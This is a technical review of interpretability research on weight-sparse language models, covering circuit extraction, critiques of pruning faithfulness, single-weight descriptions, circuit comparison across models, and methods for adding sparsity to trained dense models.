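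Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists. This suggests that they too may average over the text, in which case a sparse model could reveal how a dense one works, but other ways of tracking brackets could also get worse with length. As some broader evidence of similarity, Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model and a dense model predicted largely the same tokens poorly. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models with different random starting weights. But models can do poorly on the same tokens without predicting them in the same way, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict. A later section covers the more direct approach of training a sparse model to match a particular dense one.

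The three-step account also simplifies what the search found. Another attention layer repeats and amplifies the depth signal, but Gao and colleagues removed the repeated signal by hand and strengthened the original to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced the repeated signal with a multiple of the original plus a constant. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the repeated signal without compensating. The two signals are therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

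### Trading capability for smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and up to 1.9 billion weights in total. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same total size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

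Doubling a model's width while keeping the same number of nonzero weights halves the average number of connections per neuron, so there is less to follow, even though wider models are usually harder to understand. It also roughly quadruples the number of places where a weight could go. This allows many more arrangements of the same number of weights, which helps the model predict better.

Setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, while making the model wider improves this tradeoff. Wider models require more computing, however, and researchers have had difficulty keeping circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but usually made the circuits larger.

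Across the models on the frontier, the average circuit size ranged from several hundred edges to a few thousand. The string-closing circuit, with nine edges, is therefore much simpler than a typical one, even for tasks chosen to be simple.

### What remains hard to read

Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks, picking ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work. The third was a version of the variable-type task in which the variable is always called `current`. When the code sets `current` to an empty set or an empty string, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for that value. When `current` appears again, a second head finds the matching name and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues believe the circuit works this way, but they don't claim to have fully explained it.

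The number of edges around each mechanism indicates how hard it would be to find without a purpose-built task:

| Circuit | Parts described | Edges connected to those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out |

The explanation of the bracket circuit left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues expect that this circuit would be difficult to trace from the weights alone, and that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be far larger. People may need other AI systems to interpret those larger circuits.

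Some units in the harder tasks remain polysemantic, though much less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition may be useful, in which case setting more weights to zero won't remove it. Or the models may still be too narrow, because they have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

Many features also carry information in their size, which makes them harder to explain. If a node is simply on or off, a person only has to explain when it is on. To test how often two values are enough, Gao and colleagues put a step function at every node in a circuit. It set activations below the midpoint between two values to the lower value and the rest to the higher one. Many circuits still did their task, but others did not. Some understandable features need more than two values. The bracket circuit's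 depth signal has three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one), and some attention keys rise steadily through the text so that recent tokens get more attention.

The results were noisy, but wider models tended to perform better with the step functions, while models with more zeros tended to perform worse, even though their circuits were smaller. A model with very few connections may encode more information in each one, which would make its circuits smaller without making them proportionately easier to explain.

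### Weight-sparse models as a testbed

Gao and colleagues released their models and circuits, and other researchers have started using weight-sparse models to test interpretability methods. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied whether people can understand a single weight across all the text a model processes, not just in one task. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python rules, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`", to predict where those changes occurred.

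To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere and $L_f$ is the loss with it restored only where the rule applies. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a score of 0.75 counts as a pass. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens are not allowed, because they could pass without being specific.

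| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, but even there the test may favour sparse models. A dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one weight usually changes very little, and a small effect is harder to describe reliably.

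Most of the sparse models' weights were still unexplained, partly because the rules could use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Rules that used only the current token failed badly on it, with a best score of −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed the test may therefore have a simple purpose that the rules couldn't express.

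Two of the nine edges in the string-closing circuit scored very well, with 0.99 for the weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 and 0.98 for the weight from channel 205 to neuron 2790. Another neuron responded to numbers in general, but its incoming weights were more specialized, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A label for the whole neuron would miss this division. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

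A related testbed limits the number of active neurons but leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 100 of these neurons and used them to tell texts that activated a neuron from texts that did not. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss, 67% for a dense model with the same width, and 50% for guessing. The gain therefore came mainly from limiting activity, not from the extra neurons. As with Gao and colleagues' models, extra width could make up for sparsity. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

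Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons produced the MLP's output, so they could test whether other methods would find them. They compared a sparse autoencoder, which is trained only on the output, with a transcoder, which is trained to predict the output from the MLP's input. The average similarity between the learned features and the true neurons' output directions was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the test favours the transcoder because it has almost exactly the same form as the sparse MLP. Its advantage could be smaller on an ordinary MLP, which does not have this form.

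Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used Gao and colleagues' training method to study whether two models share a circuit. Their models had about 416 million weights, with 0% to 90% held at zero, and learned to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The researchers knew the rules behind each proof, so they could rule out changes in the task as the reason two circuits differed.

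The answer depended on how Sheng and Fu compared the circuits. The groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the same fixed rule had broken the ties in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A claim that dense and sparse models share a mechanism therefore needs a stated method of comparison, even where the models make the same mistakes, as they did on long lists.

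## Whether the small circuits show what the model computes

Most of the evidence for weight-sparse models is about the size of the circuits that a search extracts from them. But a part of a model that can do a task alone may not be the part that does it when the whole model is running.

### How pruning can build a circuit the model never used

Pruning can go wrong by removing only one of two nodes that normally cancel each other out. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and three parts affect the score $s$ of the right one. A route R of several nodes adds 4, node A adds 3, and node B subtracts 3. The right answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

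| Active parts | Score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| R, A and B (the whole model) | 4 | 98% |
| A | 3 | 95% |
| R and B | 1 | 73% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% |

In the whole model, A and B cancel, so R determines the answer. The search would still select A, because it is smaller than R and easily reaches the 86% that Gao and colleagues required. A would probably also pass their test of necessity, because deleting it from the whole model leaves B uncancelled and lowers the score to 1. A circuit can therefore look sufficient and necessary even though it leaves out the route that determines the answer.

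Normalisation can also make the nodes in a pruned circuit seem more important than they are in the full model. Before a transformer produces its output, it divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the stream's overall size is also 10. The normalised signal is 10/10 = 1. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, the total falls to 1. If the overall size also falls to 1, the normalised signal is still 1/1 = 1, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20 did.

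After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a multiplier and a constant to the model's final scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. A large multiplier can also amplify a weak signal, turning a slight preference into a confident answer. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general.

### Drori's replication

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori looked for signs of such problems. He trained two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple stories. The dense model had 128 channels, and the three sparse ones had between 1,024 and 4,096, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. He pruned them on three tasks:

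| Task | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a pronoun to a name | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Referring back to the first of two people | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
| Ending a sentence | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the objection that a dense matrix inflates the edge count doesn't apply to his result. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rough.

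Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful to what the model computes, starting with a nonsense task. He changed the pronoun task so that the correct next token was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But if 30 nodes are enough for a task the model never learned, finding a circuit of that size is weak evidence that the model does a task that way. Drori also cites earlier work in which a similar search got good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

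One of the real pronoun circuits also worked differently from the model. In the whole model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and barely to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would have missed how the model finds the name.

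Some nodes had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the whole model. In a circuit for the second task, one node was negative for female names, but in the whole model it was positive for male names. Another node's activation at the last token indicated the first person's gender in the circuit, but did not depend on the first name in the whole model. A node in a third circuit detected questions, but did not do so in the whole model. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned circuits would have been wrong for the whole model.

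Drori's last check tested the circuits on new prompts. For the second task, he pruned using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. Two rules work equally well on such prompts, but only one of them is right in general:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" | "him" | "him" |
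| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | "him" | "her" | "him" |

He pruned the model with 3,072 channels 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The whole model gave it 81% on average in those cases and 89% when the genders differed, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. It may have used that rule a little, which would help explain the drop from 89% to 81%. If so, the search found a minor part of the model instead of the whole mechanism. Either way, the circuits predicted the model's behaviour badly, and runs that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data led to very different predictions.

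All these failures come from small models and a search that set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. He later concluded that averages might have been more faithful, although a circuit for the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post who had run similar experiments generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so which method gives smaller circuits seems to depend on the setup. The failures therefore show that this kind of search can mislead researchers, but they don't show how often it misled Gao and colleagues. Their bracket-counting circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because it correctly predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model.

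Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that his results are little evidence either way on whether sparse training is promising. His reading is fair, but it leaves the main result, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, in doubt, because it comes from the same kind of search. Nobody knows whether a better search would find the same ratio.

### Stricter ways to remove the rest of the model

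Researchers already knew that the choice of ablation matters. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and finds that the faithfulness scores of three published circuits are highly sensitive to such details. The choice can also affect comparisons between dense and sparse models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned image models, finds no clear difference in circuit size between a 90%-sparse model and the dense one when removed nodes are replaced with their activations on other images instead of their average activations.

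Gao and colleagues take their standard from causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two requirements:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, the node must be able to take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting performance.

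Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. In early tests, they found the second requirement alone much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages. They argue that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because putting a model into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That argument is convincing for nodes chosen at random, but less so for a search that tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help, because such a search can pick out helpful accidents even if they are rare.

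Another remedy is to switch random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit back on, rather than leaving them all off, and require the circuit to work each time. In the example above, A would fail whenever B came back without R. But random subsets can miss failures that depend on a particular combination of nodes. If a circuit fails only when five specific nodes are all active, and each has a 50% chance of coming back, the failure will appear in only 1 in 32 trials.

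An adversarial test searches for the combination of removed nodes that lowers the score most when restored. One commenter on Drori's post recommends this test and argues that it also makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary. The search needs limits, because it could make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise in individual examples, so the commenter's group requires it to choose a single set of nodes for a whole batch of text. In the earlier example, the test would reject R alone, because restoring B without A lowers the score to 1. Circuits that pass will therefore tend to be larger.

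*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies adversarial ablation to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, parameter decomposition, splits the model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights. Removing any combination of the components that are inactive on a given input must have little effect on the output. This requirement rules out hidden cancellation like that in the example, because removing B without A would change the output. Researchers could test circuits from weight-sparse models in the same way.

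Drori tried a simpler remedy for the normalisation problem. He recorded the factor by which the whole model divided its activations on each piece of text, then used the same factor in the pruned model. In the example with 20 nodes, the two remaining nodes would then produce a signal of 1/10 = 0.1 instead of 1. Freezing the factor made the circuits much larger at a given loss, which suggests that the original circuits relied on amplification.

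Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On prompts with two people of the same gender, it improved the circuits from the model with 3,072 channels but worsened those from the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising, and notes that he tuned the search only once for each combination of model and task, so lucky or unlucky settings may have affected all 100 runs. Freezing also does nothing about cancellation, since A would still score 3 without B.

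A simple check for nodes missing from the circuits was inconclusive. Drori ranked the nodes in the whole model by how much removing each one raised the task loss, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at missed many of them. But many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no obvious meaning. He suspects that they only kept the other activations in their normal range, which would make them important to the task even if they carried no information about the answer.

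### Examining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested short rules for when a single weight matters, instead of extracting circuits. For each weight, they gave a language model the tokens that account for 90% of the change in predictions, with up to eight tokens on either side, and had it write 100 candidate rules. The best of 100 rules may fit only the quirks of one text, so they divided their text into 12 parts. They used one part to generate and choose the rules, another for a single check, and the other ten to see whether the score was stable. The text made much less difference for sparse models, where about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable across the ten parts, compared with 47% in the dense Pythia-70M.

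A rule is unlikely to pass by luck. If a rule picks out a random share $p$ of tokens, restoring the weight there recovers about $p$ of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers about $1-p$. The score is then

$$\min\big(p,\;1-(1-p)\big) = p$$

which is at most 0.5, because rules that apply to more than half of all tokens are not allowed. The pass mark is 0.75.

According to the abstract, 12–31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description that passes testing. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML version, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which is consistent with the single check rather than the stricter test on ten samples. The shares also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but sparse models had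 a higher share than dense ones in every version of the test.

The weights that mattered most were also the easiest to describe. In the sparse models, removing some weights changed the loss by at least 0.0001 per token, and about a quarter of those weights had a reliable description. Very few weights in the dense models had an effect that large.

Like the number neuron in Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron in Drori's sparse model has incoming weights with different roles. The neuron responds most strongly to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, but 66 had effects too small to study. Of the other 20, six raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, while three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". One responds to "would" and "could", seven to punctuation and three to specific words or phrases. Some of these descriptions were weak. The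 one for "would" and "could" accounted for only 27% of that weight's effect.

Most of the objections to pruned circuits don't apply here, because there is no search over combinations of removed nodes and removing one weight barely changes the normalisation. But cancellation can still mislead. In the earlier example, removing A alone lowers the score from 4 to 1, so A looks important even though A and B together contribute nothing. A weight can also look unimportant if another weight makes up for its removal.

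The new text also came from the same kind of source as the text used to derive the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the descriptions hold for unusual inputs, on which many of Drori's circuits failed. Their results are good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues extracted are faithful. Someone can know when each weight matters without knowing how the weights work together.

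### Comparing circuits across models

Sheng and Fu (July 2026) measured how much the method of comparison affects whether two models are judged to share a circuit. Their models, which have 416 million weights and were trained at five levels of sparsity, predict steps of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. For example, given proofs of p and q, a model might need to prove "(p and q) or r" by choosing the left side of the "or" and combining the two proofs.

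The main comparison was between the dense and 75%-sparse models. Overlap here is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has ten heads and they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

| Parts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Top ten attention heads, ties broken in a fixed order | 0.666 |
| Top ten attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 |
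| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Groups of connections chosen at random, favouring high scores | 0.155 |

These figures are for proofs that both models got right. The first two rows differ because of tied scores, which the same fixed rule had settled in both models. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties, and its overlap between heads was almost exactly what chance would produce. At the other sparsity levels, the groups of connections overlapped more than random choices would on average, so the dense and sparse models may share some structure.

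High overlap can be misleading too, so an overlap score means little unless it is compared with the overlap between random circuits of the same size. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but for the 75%-sparse model, such random circuits had an overlap of 0.75–0.77.

Circuit size was more stable in some respects. Sheng and Fu ranked models by circuit size after starting their final stage of training from different checkpoints. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention, but it changed for one type of circuit when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. One model may therefore have smaller circuits than another only at some levels of permitted loss. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that sparse models had a similar advantage across a range of target losses.

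Sheng and Fu also tested whether their circuits predicted the effect of changing the model. They identified nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for the simpler rules it used. Removing these nodes from a 75%-sparse model cut its accuracy on combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the nodes help to combine rules, because general damage to the model would probably have affected the simpler proofs too. The result was less clear when they removed smaller sets of these nodes and compared them with similar nodes from the rest of the circuit, as the selective effect then varied from task to task.

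### What a convincing test would require

A convincing test would fix the circuit and its explanation in advance, then check whether they predict what the whole model does. It should include prompts that differ from those used for pruning, especially ones on which two plausible explanations disagree, such as Drori's prompts with two people of the same gender. The nodes should respond the same way in the circuit as in the whole model. The circuit should also keep working when an adversary restores other parts of the model, with normalisation frozen and no adjustment to the final scores.

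The search for small circuits needs controls. Running it on nonsense tasks would show how small a circuit it can build for a behaviour the model never learned, and a circuit for a real task should be clearly smaller. Repeating it from different random starting points would show whether the explanation depends on where the search starts. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers also report how they extracted the circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

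Dense and sparse models with the same pretraining loss would then have to go through the same test. Drori similarly proposes, as a next step, choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Both kinds of model would probably need larger circuits to pass. If the sparse model's circuits grew by no more than the dense model's, they would still be smaller, but they might become too large for a person to follow.

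## Adding sparsity to models that are already trained

Even a perfectly faithful circuit from a weight-sparse model trained from scratch describes only that model. The language models people use are dense and already trained, so several groups have tried to add sparsity afterwards. They retrain a dense model to rely on fewer connections, train a sparse model to work alongside it, or rewrite its weights in a sparser form.

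### Closing most attention connections

An ordinary attention head gives every earlier token at least a tiny share of its attention, because softmax never produces an exact zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned trained models so that most of these connections close completely. Each pair of tokens gets a gate $A_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1. The gate that lets token $i$ receive information from token $j$ opens at random with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the first token's query, $k_j$ is the second token's key and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The head's output is then

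$$\Big[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big]V$$

The gates act after the softmax, so closing one doesn't increase the remaining shares. A head with nothing useful to add can close all its gates and send nothing, which an ordinary head cannot do.

Most of the penalties in earlier sections require a researcher to choose a strength λ and then accept whatever loss results. Draye and colleagues choose the acceptable loss instead. Training solves

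$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le\tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is the next-token loss and $\tau$ is the target. An automatic weighting enforces the limit. When the loss is above the target, training concentrates on prediction, and when the loss is below it, training closes more gates.

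| Model | Length of texts | Open connections | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.501 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.287 |

According to the abstract, the models retain their original loss, which is nearly true. OLMo's perplexity rose by about 4%, and the model kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

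The models are less simple than the percentages suggest. In a text of 512 tokens, there are 131,328 ways to pair a token with itself or an earlier one. If 0.44% of those connections are open, OLMo has about one open connection per token in each head, or more than 1,000 per token across its 1,024 heads. The same calculation for GPT-2 gives about ten per token across the whole model. The texts were also short, since 64 tokens is only about 50 words. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on tasks that need dense or long-range attention, such as combining details from a long document.

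To find circuits, they used pairs of prompts that differ in the detail that decides the answer. One prompt was "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where the next two digits should be above 63, and its partner replaced 1363 with 1301. They ranked components by their effect on the answer, then kept the fewest needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens, so most of the reduction came from fewer connections within each head. The clearest case was repeating a string of letters, where the sparse version of GPT-2 needed nine heads instead of 61, and each of the nine attended to a single letter a fixed distance back.

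Each of these circuits explains the model's behavior on one prompt. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance over many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original for the task about years. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different years. If so, the circuit for 1363 might not explain how the model handles 1420.

Sparse attention also made it easier to trace how features influence one another. Researchers can graph these influences, but they travel between tokens through attention heads, and dozens of heads may contribute to a single link in the graph. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", most of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small" passed through five heads in the sparse GPT-2 and more than 40 in the original. Over ten such graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens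 to account for 90% of a typical link, and the calculation took minutes instead of hours.

### Influential connections and influential words

An older study seems to contradict these results. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues trained networks to judge whether reviews were positive and to sort texts by topic. They replaced softmax with a function that can give exact zeros, but found no evidence that the few positions that received attention revealed which words had decided the answer.

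The reason is that attention applies to internal representations, and by that stage each position already holds information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 if a single word influences a position and 1 if all words influence it equally. For transformers with sparse attention, the average was between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.48 to 0.76 for ordinary attention. On film reviews, sparser attention also matched the importance of the input words less well. (They add that influence spread over more words as attention became sparser, but their printed correlations have the opposite sign, given how they define the sparsity setting.)

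Meister and colleagues wanted to know which words mattered, while Draye and colleagues wanted to know which connections carried the information. An open connection from the fifth token to the eighth shows where information moved, but not what it was or which word it first came from. Finding that out requires tracing the information back through the earlier layers, as Draye and colleagues did with features. They also closed connections in every layer, which should limit how much the positions mix, but they did not test whether the open connections identify the influential words.

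### Condensing one behaviour at a time

Sparse attention affects everything a model does. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains a model to concentrate one named behaviour in as few connections as possible. Each attention head and each MLP counts as one node, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one can reach the other. GPT-2 has 2,041 edges and Qwen3-4B, the model with the most, has 43,993. Each edge has a switch. A closed edge carries the activation from a second prompt that has the same form but a different answer, so the activation looks normal but contains the wrong information. The goal is

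$$\min_{z,\theta}\lVert z\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{acc}(z,\theta)\ge \mathrm{acc}_{\text{full}}-0.05,\qquad \rho(\theta)\le 1.05$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of open edges, acc is accuracy on the behaviour and $\rho$ is the model's perplexity on other text, divided by the original model's. The original weights stay fixed, and $\theta$ contains the weights of an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts them. There are far too many combinations of edges to try them all, so the method repeats four steps:

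1. Estimate how much each open edge contributes to the behaviour.
2. Close the 30% of edges that contribute least.
3. Repair the damage by training the adapter, for up to 500 steps, until the model's output through the remaining edges resembles the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if both limits hold on new examples. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

The repair step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. If it rewarded only correct answers, the adapter could relearn the task through whatever edges were left, and the circuit would hardly reflect the original computation.

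Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the best existing search found in the unchanged model, by a geometric mean factor of 8.1.

| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges |
|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern of words | 18.2 times |
| Choosing the right name in "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" | 17.7 times |
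| Making a verb agree with its subject | 5.1 times |
| Naming the next argument in a description of a Python function | 2.7 times |

Most of this came from the retraining. Without this repair step, the same loop produced circuits 7.4 times as large. Repairing the model with every edge open did not concentrate the behaviour, so the method needs both pruning and repair. It was less effective where the limit on general perplexity stopped the pruning early. In the two combinations where it did worse than the ordinary search, its circuits had about twice as many edges.

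When a circuit is very small, a computer can test every subset of its edges, which would take too long for larger circuits. A circuit of 13 edges, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested 19 circuits this way and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that worked, while one circuit of 12 edges needed only three. The test shows whether a circuit has unnecessary edges, but not whether it is faithful, because it never switches the removed edges back on, which is how hidden cancellation would be detected.

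The edge counts are also incomplete. The smallest circuits, in two Gemma models, have only three or four edges, but these edges connect whole heads and MLPs, so they explain much less than the nine edges of the string-closing circuit. The counts also exclude the adapter, which changes weights throughout the model.

Condensation also reduces the model's general ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%. This exceeded the 5% limit because the limit applied to a different mixture of text. Condensing one behaviour did not make the other three easier to isolate with an ordinary search. Each behaviour needs its own run, which took a median of about three hours on one graphics processor, and each run produces a different altered model.

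### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to explain a dense model, without changing it, by training a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers. They connected the two models with bridges, one before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts them back.

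Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss. The first makes the bridges accurate translators:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\big)$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations at point $i$, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations. The other two terms train hybrids of the models to make the same predictions as the dense model. One hybrid starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, and the other does the reverse. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse blocks, but eight blocks allow 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues used only hybrids that switch once.

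They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and transferring the change to the dense one. The four-layer sparse model closed strings in much the same way as the circuit described earlier, using one channel whose sign depended on the kind of quotation mark. The researchers took a string that opened with a double quote and calculated how much this channel would have to change to match its value in a single-quoted string. They used the bridge to convert that difference into a change across the dense model's activations. As they applied more of the change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

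A second test used a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those starting with `while`. Transferring its value to the line `return True` made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues call both results preliminary.

The quotation-mark test is good evidence that the bridge found a direction in the dense model's activations that encodes whether a quote is single or double, but much weaker evidence that the dense model works this out in the same way as the sparse model. Researchers can often find such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting a dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted ones. A stronger test would be to transfer changes at every step of the sparse circuit, including the signal that marks where the string opened, and check that each has the predicted effect on the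 dense model.

Training a bridged sparse model to match a frontier model on all its text would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest using only text that involves a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

### Rewriting the weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the dense model's weights. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose entries are mostly zero. The product passes through a row of new intermediate units. Each unit takes its input from a few places, as listed in one column of $A$, and sends its output to a few places, as listed in one row of $B$. The method minimises

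$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K$$

where $h$ is an input to the matrix and $K$ is the number of nonzero entries allowed. Because the error is an average over activations from real text, the approximation is most accurate for the inputs that the model usually receives.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in each of several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B. At equal loss, their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoder features. Counting connections favours their method, because a transcoder feature can connect to every input and output, but they report that their circuits also tended to use fewer units.

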